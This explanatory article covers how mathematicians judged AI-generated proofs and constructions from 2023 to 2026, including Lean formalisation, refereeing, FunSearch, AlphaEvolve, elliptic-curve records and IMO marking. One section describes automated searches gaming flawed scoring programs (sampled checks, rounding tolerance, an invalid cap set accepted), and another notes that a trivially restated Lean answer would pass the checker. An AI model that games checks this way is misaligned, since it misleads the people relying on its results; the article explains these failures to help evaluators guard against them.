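# How mathematicians judged AI-generated proofs and constructions, 2023 to 2026

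## What mathematicians check when they judge a proof

A proof is an argument that shows why a mathematical statement must hold in every case it covers. Trying a few pairs of even numbers suggests that the sum of two even numbers is always even, but only a proof explains why no pair can fail, as The Indian Express put it in an article on AI and mathematics. Later results rest on earlier ones, so a mistake in one proof can undermine a lot of later work. Until recently, people wrote proofs for other people to read. Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems began to supply proofs too, at first for competition problems and questions about small combinatorial objects, then for well-known open problems, and in November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had to decide whether these results were right and whether they were worth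 having, and most of their procedures for doing so had been designed for human authors.

### Constructions, written proofs and formal proofs

The simplest result an AI system can produce is a construction, an explicit mathematical object showing that something exists or that a known bound can be improved. By 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, researchers were using AI to look for sets of grid points in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. On a three-by-three grid of points, the four corners of a rectangle one unit wide and two units high are such a set, because any three of them form a triangle with sides 1, 2 and √5. Anyone can check this in a minute, and a computer can check much larger sets in the same way. The rectangle doesn't show whether a set of five points is possible, and ruling that out takes an argument about every possible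 choice of five.

A written proof is an argument of that kind in ordinary mathematical language. One line is enough to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even: if m = 2a and n = 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. The reader fills in what the line leaves out, such as the fact that a + b is a whole number.

A formal proof leaves nothing out. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, described it as a proof with every inference checked "all the way back to the foundational axioms of mathematics". Because there are so many inferences, a computer does the checking, with a program called a proof assistant. Most of the formal proofs that matter here are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The theorem on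 even numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
example (m n : Nat) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm⟩
```

The sign ∃ means "there is". The first two lines state the theorem. The next two unpack the assumptions, and the last gives a + b as the required number and cites the distributive law by its name in Lean. If the last line gave a * b instead, Lean would reject the file.

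The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects each logical step. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) reported in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the kernel of HOL Light, an older assistant, is a few hundred lines of code. Its logic has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. If the kernel is sound, mistakes elsewhere in the system cannot let a false theorem through. Lean users also share a library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, so that they don't have to start from the axioms each time. Mathlib contains some statements that nobody had proved when they were added. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a project whose additions included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

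### Right, new, and worth having

Asking whether a proof is "right" runs together questions that have different answers and need different skills.

A proof is valid if each step follows from what came before. Mathematicians agree on this more reliably than scholars in most fields do on their own questions, because anyone who doubts a step can ask for more detail, down to the axioms if necessary. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Others found a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson acknowledged it and withdrew his claim.

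But a valid argument may prove something other than the intended statement. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. If they start at 0, there are solutions, since 0ⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ, and an AI system could produce a formally certified "refutation" of a true theorem. No kernel can catch this, because the mistake is a mismatch between the formal statement and what people meant by it. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list "Is the formalization the same?" and "Ensuring the proof proves" as separate challenges.

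Whether a result is new depends on what has already been published. Klowden and Tao note that AI search tools have found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure papers, and neither a referee's check of the steps nor a proof assistant would reveal that a result is old. Judging whether a new result matters is even harder. Klowden and Tao argue that the effort of proving things used to filter out some unimportant problems, because people worked painstakingly on problems their colleagues cared about and seldom had to say what made a problem interesting. That filter is lost when proofs take little effort to produce.

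Mathematicians also consider what people can learn from a proof. Collas (2026), writing on mathematics and AI, quotes William Thurston's view that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". A valid proof can provide little of this, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme example so far. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after finding it with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to wording quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the arguments in it. Hundreds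 of papers and books work out what follows if the hypothesis is true, and the people who wrote them gain a great deal from a trustworthy confirmation, but the proof has so far offered very little to anyone who hoped for a new method.

Evaluators can accept a wrong proof (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A reader who distrusts everything unfamiliar will rarely accept a wrong proof but will reject some correct ones.

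### How refereeing works, and where trust comes in

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, an editor asks one or more experts in the area to referee it. They report on whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new and interesting enough, and whether the exposition is clear, and the editor uses their reports to decide whether to publish. Klowden and Tao write that referees reliably verify every line only for the most prominent results. Papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and referees rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", an experienced reader's early impression of whether an argument is credible. An argument makes a better impression if it has a clear strategy and explains where the real difficulty lies and how the method resembles others that have worked. Referees check plausible claims lightly but are very sceptical of surprising ones, even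 those that later survive a line-by-line reading.

Klowden and Tao offer this as testimony from inside academic life, without measurements, but the mechanism they describe makes sense for human authors. People with good mathematical intuition tend to make mistakes that can be repaired, and people without it tend to leave visible signs of trouble, so trust in the author replaces some of the checking.

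That trust has failed even with leading mathematicians. Everybody had good reason to trust Vladimir Voevodsky, and study groups had been reading and using one of his papers since 1993 without noticing an error. He discovered that a key lemma was wrong as stated only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. By then the false acceptance had lasted more than six years. Voevodsky was able to prove a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications.

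In some fields, hardly anyone is able to check a proof. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes fields with fewer than a dozen active researchers, and reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, turned to the formalisation community in 2020 because no one else knew the subject well enough to vouch for his argument. Half a year later, the community told him that it held. Formalisation also changes whom collaborators have to trust. In Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Terence Tao said that more than 20 people contributed to a Lean proof he organised, and that he did not need to check their work line by line.

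### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is the standard example of a proof that referees tried to check completely and could not. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It divides space into cells, which reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbours, and represents the neighbours as a graph, a network of points and edges. A computer lists every graph that could belong to a counterexample, and further computation rules them out one at a time. Hales's calculations took more than 50,000 lines of code, and Ferguson's took another 137,000.

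The *Annals of Mathematics* had accepted computer-assisted proofs on the understanding that teams of referees would check the computer sections thoroughly, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. It appointed a panel of twelve for Hales's proof. Most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest, where participants tested particular assertions and found each one essentially correct. But much of the proof consisted of inequalities with little internal structure, so checking one gave no particular reason to believe the next. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit". *A Human Story of Curiosity and Relevance* (2026) reports that they worked for five years and were "99%" confident. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission and without complete certification.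 The *Annals* adopted a new policy under which referees would examine how the authors had guarded against error but need not check the computer part of a proof line by line.

The referees were right to be confident that the theorem was true, but the written proof was less complete than they knew. While preparing a more detailed version, Hales and his collaborators found an incomplete argument in the central estimate, and completing it took a substantial new section.

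Frustrated by the delay, Hales had meanwhile announced a project in 2003 to give a formal proof, which a large international group completed in 2014. It took an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines. With volume kept out of the statement for simplicity, what the group proved reads as follows. Let V be any set of points in space no two of which are closer than 2 (the centres of balls of radius 1). Then there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

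|V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²,

where the left side counts the centres inside a sphere of radius r. A person still has to see that this is Kepler's claim. N balls of radius 1 have total volume (4/3)πN, and the container has volume (4/3)πr³, so the balls account for a share N/r³ of it, give or take those that stick out at the edge. Dividing the inequality by r³ bounds that share by π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks to nothing as the container grows.

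Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors while formalising the proof. They had reorganised it around a different way of dividing space, so they were careful to say that the formal proof establishes the theorem but does not verify the text that the twelve referees had struggled with.

### The AI systems whose work mathematicians judged

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produces constructions through program search. A language model writes many short programs that each try to build a good object, and a scoring program measures the results. The system keeps the best tenth and builds on them over tens of thousands of rounds, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). Across 67 problems, it slightly improved the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36. The score measures how good an object is, but people have to work out why it is good. In October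 2025, a group that included Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson asked AlphaEvolve for permutations with a large value of a certain invariant. It returned about 50 lines of code, which shrank to about five when the number of shuffled items was a power of 2. Reading those lines led the group to enormous hypercubes, which they had not asked for.

DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean. Its developers translated about 80 million statements into formal language and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When given a hard problem, it generates millions of similar ones and trains on them. Lean checks its proofs, but the process is slow. Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof must prove from scratch any theorem Lean does not yet contain, whereas a mathematician would cite it. Klowden and Tao also found redundant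 and inexplicable steps in its verified olympiad solutions.

General language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write proofs in ordinary prose, with no guarantee that they are correct. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a question about an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov had introduced in 1983. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful fragments. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine. He checked each attempt, kept what was sound and fed it back to the model. He had a proof of a simplified case after about 12 hours over three days, and of the full result a few days later.

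By 2026 the same model could write proofs both in prose and in Lean. Claude produced a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, though it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians read the argument while another staff member worked with Claude on a formal version.

### Timeline

- **December 2023:** Google DeepMind publishes FunSearch, a program search that finds larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known.
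- **January 2024:** DeepMind publishes AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems.
- **July 2024:** AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solve four of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result.
- **July 2025:** Several AI models solve five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI staff credit GPT-5 with solving open problems of Paul Erdős; the model had found existing solutions in the literature.
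- **3 November 2025:** Tao and colleagues post the AlphaEvolve results on 67 problems.
- **12 November 2025:** *Nature* publishes the AlphaProof paper.
- **February 2026:** In the First Proof challenge, AI models solve over half of ten research-level questions within a week.
- **20 May 2026:** OpenAI announces that a model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.
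- **July 2026:** A 1.2-million-line Lean proof of that disproof follows, written with human involvement, as the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, records.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI claims a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Anthropic says Claude has formalised a known proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days.
- **6 October 2026:** OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts at once (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results).
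- **7 October 2026:** OpenAI withdraws three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them.
- **20 November 2026:** Alpöge releases the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, with Tristan Buckmaster, announces a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Hours later Ravi Vakil announces a rival 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI.
- **21 November 2026:** The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certify Alpöge's proof.
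- **After the certification:** Alpöge says that his talk of a 250,000-page proof was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that no readable account of the argument exists yet, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it recognises a solution.

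## Constructions that a computer can score

Language models make many mistakes, but these matter little when a computer can test every answer and discard the bad ones, as it can for many constructions. A scoring program checks whether an object has the required property and returns a number, such as how many points the object contains. Google DeepMind (2023) built its system FunSearch around such a program and claimed to have made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model.

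### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried FunSearch on cap sets. Here, a point in n dimensions is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known at the time had 496 of them.

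The researchers write the scoring program and a skeleton, which is a program that builds a cap set but lacks one function. The skeleton goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The missing function sets the priorities, and its first version can simply give every point a zero. FunSearch then puts a couple of the better versions found so far into a prompt, in order of score, and has a language model write the next version. It runs the new program, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. A run repeats this loop about a million times, with several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

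In eight dimensions the search produced a set of 512 points. To check it, take any two points in the set. They determine the third point on their line: where the two digits agree, the third point repeats the digit, and where they differ, it has the remaining one. There are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and for each of them the third point must be missing from the set. A few lines of Python are enough:

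```
def is_cap_set(points):
    s = set(points)
    for i, a in enumerate(points):
        for b in points[:i]:
            third = tuple((-x - y) % 3 for x, y in zip(a, b))
            if third in s:
                return False
    return True
```

An ordinary computer can run this check in about a second, so nobody has to trust the language model. The check doesn't show whether a set of 513 points exists. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the FunSearch team, helped prove in 2016 that cap sets in n dimensions cannot grow faster than about 2.756ⁿ, and constructions can only approach that limit from below.

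Because FunSearch returns a program, people can read how it builds the object. In a related search, the team noticed in the code that a good solution stayed the same when its coordinates rotated within groups of three. They then searched only among objects with this symmetry, found larger ones, and raised the known growth rate of cap sets from about 2.218 to 2.220. When the work came out, Ellenberg said he had learned something from studying the programs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was less enthusiastic in his review, describing FunSearch as a genetic algorithm, a search by mutation and selection, with a language model supplying the mutations. The two views are compatible, because Ellenberg could learn from the code whether or not the model understood cap sets, and much of the mathematics was already in the skeleton that people had written.

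### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole programs hundreds of lines long, so it depends less on a skeleton. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, starting a new one every day or two. It fell short of the best known result on only eight of them.

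Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have found any one of the results in a few months. His group needed a day or two for each, often without expertise in the area. Terence Tao, another member of the group, warned in the same article of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". His warning applies more to the single records that companies announce than to the 67 problems, because the group also reported its failures on those problems.

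AlphaEvolve matched the known optimal arrangement of tiles for one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A scoring program can check that the tiles fit and count them, but a contestant also has to prove that no arrangement does better. For several famous conjectures, Tao wrote on his blog, the searches returned the objects that mathematicians already believed to be the best and found no counterexample. This is weak evidence for those conjectures, since a search can miss a counterexample.

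Sometimes the search led to a theorem. A Kakeya set over a finite number system contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make such a set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction that followed a general pattern. The program had scored only particular cases, but Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that reasons at length, worked out a formula for the construction's size and proved it for every case. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean.

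### How searches exploit a scoring program

The Python function above never checks that the digits are 0, 1 or 2. If a search submits all 2,187 points whose first digit is 3 and whose other seven digits are valid, the function accepts a "cap set" more than four times the size of the record. This happens because the third point that the function computes always starts with 0, 1 or 2, so it is never in the set. FunSearch's skeleton avoids this error by taking its points from the list of 6,561 valid ones.

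A search that tries many programs and keeps whatever scores well tends to find flaws in the scoring program. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this repeatedly. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it only at sample points, the search can settle on a function that dips below zero between those points.

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. If a scoring program checked the sofa's position only at certain moments, the search could produce a sofa that cut through the wall between them. Tao explained that the group counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. This could give a valid sofa a score below its true area, which the group accepted in order to exclude impossible shapes. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known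 sofa, which Joseph Gerver had described in 1992.

Rounding is harder to guard against. Suppose the task is to write 3x²y using multiples of as few cubes as possible, where each cube is the cube of an expression like x + 2y. Exactly three are necessary. But

((x + ty)³ − x³) / t = 3x²y + 3txy² + t²y³

uses only two, and when t is a billionth the unwanted terms on the right almost vanish. A scoring program that ignores errors smaller than a millionth will accept the two-cube answer, although no exact one exists. Making t smaller improves the match without ever completing it. The remedy is exact arithmetic, or strict bounds on the rounding error, and someone has to think of it before the search starts. Much of the expert work in this procedure therefore goes into the scoring program, and a person who reads only the final score cannot tell how well it was done.

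### Forty-eight multiplications

Approximate solutions of this sort also appear in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists complex matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's improvements. That result became the system's most disputed record.

The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and called it the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.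 The researchers rounded the coefficients to whole and half numbers so that a computer could confirm the scheme exactly.

Readers soon pointed to older methods that seemed at least as good. Shmuel Winograd had published one in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman had brought the number down to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method rests on an identity for a row a₁, …, a₄ and a column b₁, …, b₄:

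a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₃ + b₄)(a₄ + b₃) − a₁a₂ − a₃a₄ − b₁b₂ − b₃b₄

Each of the 16 entries needs the two products in brackets, which makes 32. The products a₁a₂ and a₃a₄ depend only on the row, so the four rows add eight more. The four columns add another eight, for a total of 48.

But multiplying out the first bracketed product gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so Winograd's identity fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's scheme both work on blocks, so one can apply them repeatedly to matrices of any size. For large n × n matrices, this takes about n^2.807 multiplications with Strassen's method and about n^2.792 with the new scheme. DeepMind's claim was right for schemes that work on blocks, but wrong if "4×4 complex matrices" is read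 literally.

Both methods use 48 multiplications, so the count could not settle the question. That required people who knew the literature of the 1960s and understood why the order of multiplication matters. Claims to have solved open problems raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The value of the gain is a separate question. Theoretical methods had already brought the exponent below 2.38, though they are too cumbersome to use. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found the scheme interesting enough to produce a version without complex numbers.

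### When the score misses the discovery

A score can also understate the value of a result. The permutation study by Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and others began as a search for large values of one quantity, and the scoring program measured only that. The group found enormous hypercubes by reading the code, but the program did not score them separately. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". The group's members valued the hypercubes most, and would have missed them if they had only recorded the output as a number in a table.

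Finding it took several specialists who cared about the problem for different reasons. It also took some luck, because the program was short enough to read easily only in a special case. Williamson said that most such experiments don't work, but he can now run one in 20 minutes instead of two weeks, so he can tolerate the failures.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists look for its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing further lines through known points gives infinitely many more. Some curves need more than one starting point. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

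High ranks are rare, and records used to last for years. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) traces them from a curve of rank at least 24 in 2000 to one of at least 28, found by Noam Elkies in 2006. Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 only in 2024. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that they searched the family that had produced the 2006 curve, in which every curve has 17 independent points, and found one with 12 more.

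In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to beat that record twice. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* prints a prompt in which they told Claude to submit a file with the five coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of exactly 30 independent points. They also excluded singular curves, which cross themselves or come to a sharp point. Some singular curves have unlimited independent rational points, so allowing them would make the task easy. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* records a curve of rank at least 30, which someone submitted on 20 August under the name "ranksunbounded". Three days later Howell submitted a curve of rank at least 31.

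To check such a submission, a computer first puts each point into the equation, using exact arithmetic. It then calculates the regulator, a number that is zero if some of the points depend on the others. For Howell's curve, Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹. The rounding that makes the two-cube answer look right is not a concern here, because the regulator is so far from zero.

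The listed points prove only that the rank is at least 31, since there could be another independent point that nobody has found. To show that the rank is exactly 31, Alpöge and Howell had to assume well-known conjectures, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The points also don't show how anyone found the curve, or whether the method would work again.

The record changed hands again in October. University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), in Andrej Dujella's record tables, lists 32 independent points on a curve by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. The two coefficients in its equation have 71 and 106 digits. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that the three "have the record again". Neither the table nor the post mentions AI, so it is unclear whether the three mathematicians used any.

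On 19 November Konstantin Kakaes covered the contest in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The October result shows that Claude's August records were within reach of experts who knew the field. But it is weak evidence of a limit on AI, because the lead was only one after three months in which the record rose by three.

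Opinions also differ on how much the records matter. When the record rank reached 29, Dujella told Quanta Magazine (2024) that it had been "a big question whether this barrier could be broken". The larger question, whether ranks can grow without limit, remains open. Most experts once thought they could, but more recent evidence suggests they can't. A curve of rank 32 shows only that any limit must be at least 32.

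## How AI solutions were marked at the International Mathematical Olympiad

No scoring program can mark a written proof, so a person has to read it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students that began in 1959, mathematicians read hundreds of proofs in a few days and give each one a mark. AI companies began testing their systems on the contest's problems, which are new every year, and comparing the results with the students' medals. The companies followed the contest's marking procedure to varying degrees, and much of the resulting dispute was about the parts they left out.

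### From script to score

Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. They may use only writing and drawing instruments. Each problem is worth up to seven points, awarded in whole numbers, so a perfect score is 42. The leaders of the national teams form a jury, which approves a marking scheme for each problem before the contest starts.

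After the exams, the leader and deputy leader of each team assess their own students' scripts. The host provides markers, called coordinators, who assess the same scripts independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's leaders to agree on a score. If they can't agree, they take the case to the problem captain, who heads the coordinators for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury. The leaders of the country that proposed the problem, rather than the host's coordinators, decide the marks of the host's own students, with the problem captain's help.

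Evan Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the coordinators' work. They solve the problem themselves and then, before seeing any scripts, try to predict what students will write. In 2024 his problem was about a snail called Turbo, who has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Turbo starts anywhere in the first row and moves between neighbouring squares. A monster sends him back to the first row, but he remembers where it was. Students had to find how many attempts he needs to be certain of getting across.

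The answer is three. Two attempts may not be enough, because he may meet a monster in the first square he enters in the second row, and on his next attempt another in the first square he enters in the third. To succeed in three, he first walks along the second row until he meets its monster. If it is not at either end of the row, he can pass it on the left or the right, go down to the third row and step sideways into the square below the monster. The third row has only one monster, so it can block only one of these two routes. He can then go straight down, because that column's only monster is above him. If the first monster is at the end of the row, he can pass it on only one side and needs a more complicated plan.

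Chen's team gave one point for the idea behind the easier case and one for the idea behind the harder case. The easier case covers 2,021 of the 2,023 places where the first monster could be, but a student who found only that argument could expect just one point. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

The coordinators had proved that every optimal strategy for Turbo fits one pattern, so they were unlikely to see an unexpected correct solution. For Chen's problem in 2025, however, they argued at length about deducting marks for a mistake that he thinks no student made, and they failed to plan for some actual mistakes, such as one wrong value in a construction that otherwise worked.

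When a solution falls outside the marking scheme, coordinators first decide whether the proof is complete. A complete proof should not lose points for taking an unusual route. If there is a gap, they judge how serious it is and compare it with gaps in other scripts. The student's leaders make the best honest case for a higher mark, and the coordinators try to treat every country alike. Marking guidance for USEMO, a similar contest, separates essentially solved problems, which earn 5 to 7 points, from unsolved ones, which earn 0 to 2. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare and tend to go to work that the scheme doesn't cover.

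Marking takes a lot of expert time. Chen's team needed most of a day to draft the Turbo marking scheme, and he then read scripts from three in the afternoon until one in the morning. In 2025 he read about a hundred scripts. Even with this preparation, he often spent his meetings with leaders explaining what the scheme meant.

At most half the contestants normally receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so the score needed for gold varies each year with the contestants' results. The regulations restrict entry to school students under 20 and have no clause on AI. When a company announces a "gold medal", it means its system's score would have earned a student gold.

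### Marking after Lean had checked the proof

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's Olympiad problems. People translated the problems into formal languages, including Lean, and translated the proofs back into ordinary mathematics. The systems needed two to three days of computation, but students get nine hours in total.

DeepMind asked two outside experts, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers and the software developer Joseph Myers, to judge its systems' solutions, according to a press report reposted on Readwise. Both had won IMO gold. Myers also chaired the committee that chose the shortlist of problems for the 2024 contest, as PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems* (2024) noted. Scientific American reported that the two men used the same criteria as for the human contestants. They gave full marks for four problems and nothing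 for the other two, including the Turbo problem, which neither system solved. The total was 28 points. Gold required 29, a score that 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024).

For the problems that AlphaProof solved, Lean's kernel had already accepted every step, so Gowers and Myers didn't need to search for gaps in the logic. But somebody still had to compare the formal problem with the one the students received. The first problem in 2024 shows what can go wrong. It asks for all real numbers α such that

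⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. If α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. If α = 1, the condition fails at n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3. The full answer is that α must be an even whole number.

In Lean, the result is an equation between two sets:

{α : the condition holds for every n} = {even whole numbers}

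A system has to supply the right-hand side of the equation and then prove that the two sides are equal. If it copied the left-hand side, which only restates the problem, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any set equals itself. A student who handed that in would get no points. A person can see at a glance that "even whole numbers" is a real answer and the copy is not, but Lean's kernel has no rule for distinguishing them.

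DeepMind had chosen its own judges, but that mattered less with proofs of this kind. Lean had checked the steps, and anyone could compare the formal statements with the original problems, so the judges had little room to be lenient. Lean also has no partial credit, and all 28 points came from complete solutions.

Gowers was struck by the ideas in some of the proofs, which he called "a magic key", though the marking scheme gave no points for surprising ideas. He thought the running time would probably fall as the systems became more efficient. The *Nature* paper explaining how AlphaProof worked came sixteen months after Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

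### Three ways to claim five problems in 2025

In a June 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), before the next contest, Myers wrote that AI solutions in prose could be compared fairly with students' only if markers used the same schemes for both. Those schemes are not public, so he thought companies should have approached the organisers well in advance and arranged for coordinators to mark the AI scripts after finishing the human ones on the same problems.

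Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, wrote that IMO coordinators had graded the solutions from Google DeepMind's model by the criteria they used for students. The model, an advanced version of Deep Think, read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems completely, for 35 points. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score in a statement that DeepMind published, and added that the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

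OpenAI recruited its own markers. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, who wrote that an experimental model had worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes him as saying that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently. They reached what he called a "unanimous consensus", according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. The total was again 35, for the same five problems.

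Other companies submitted formal proofs. The mathematician Emily Riehl reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the start-up Harmonic had posted formal proofs for five problems, which would also be worth 35 points if each earned full marks. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, solved four and reached a silver-medal level. These systems needed days, and people had to rewrite the problems in a form the systems could handle. About two months before the contest, the IMO invited OpenAI to take part in a formal version, but OpenAI declined because it was concentrating on ordinary language, according to its researcher Noam Brown.

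The former medallists who marked OpenAI's solutions could certainly recognise a correct olympiad proof. The arrangement was weak because OpenAI chose them and they presumably had no access to the confidential marking schemes. The IMO doesn't let host coordinators decide the marks of the host's own team, even though those coordinators have the official scheme.

That mattered because 35 was exactly the score needed for gold, so one deduction on any of the five problems would have turned either company's gold into silver. Chen counted 45 contestants tied on 35 points. The marking scheme for his own problem, number 3, was so harsh that he several times had to call the problem captain to confirm it to a leader. A panel without the scheme could easily have given 7 to a solution that the coordinators would have marked down to 6. The panel would then have been wrong about the mark, but the proof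 might still have been essentially right.

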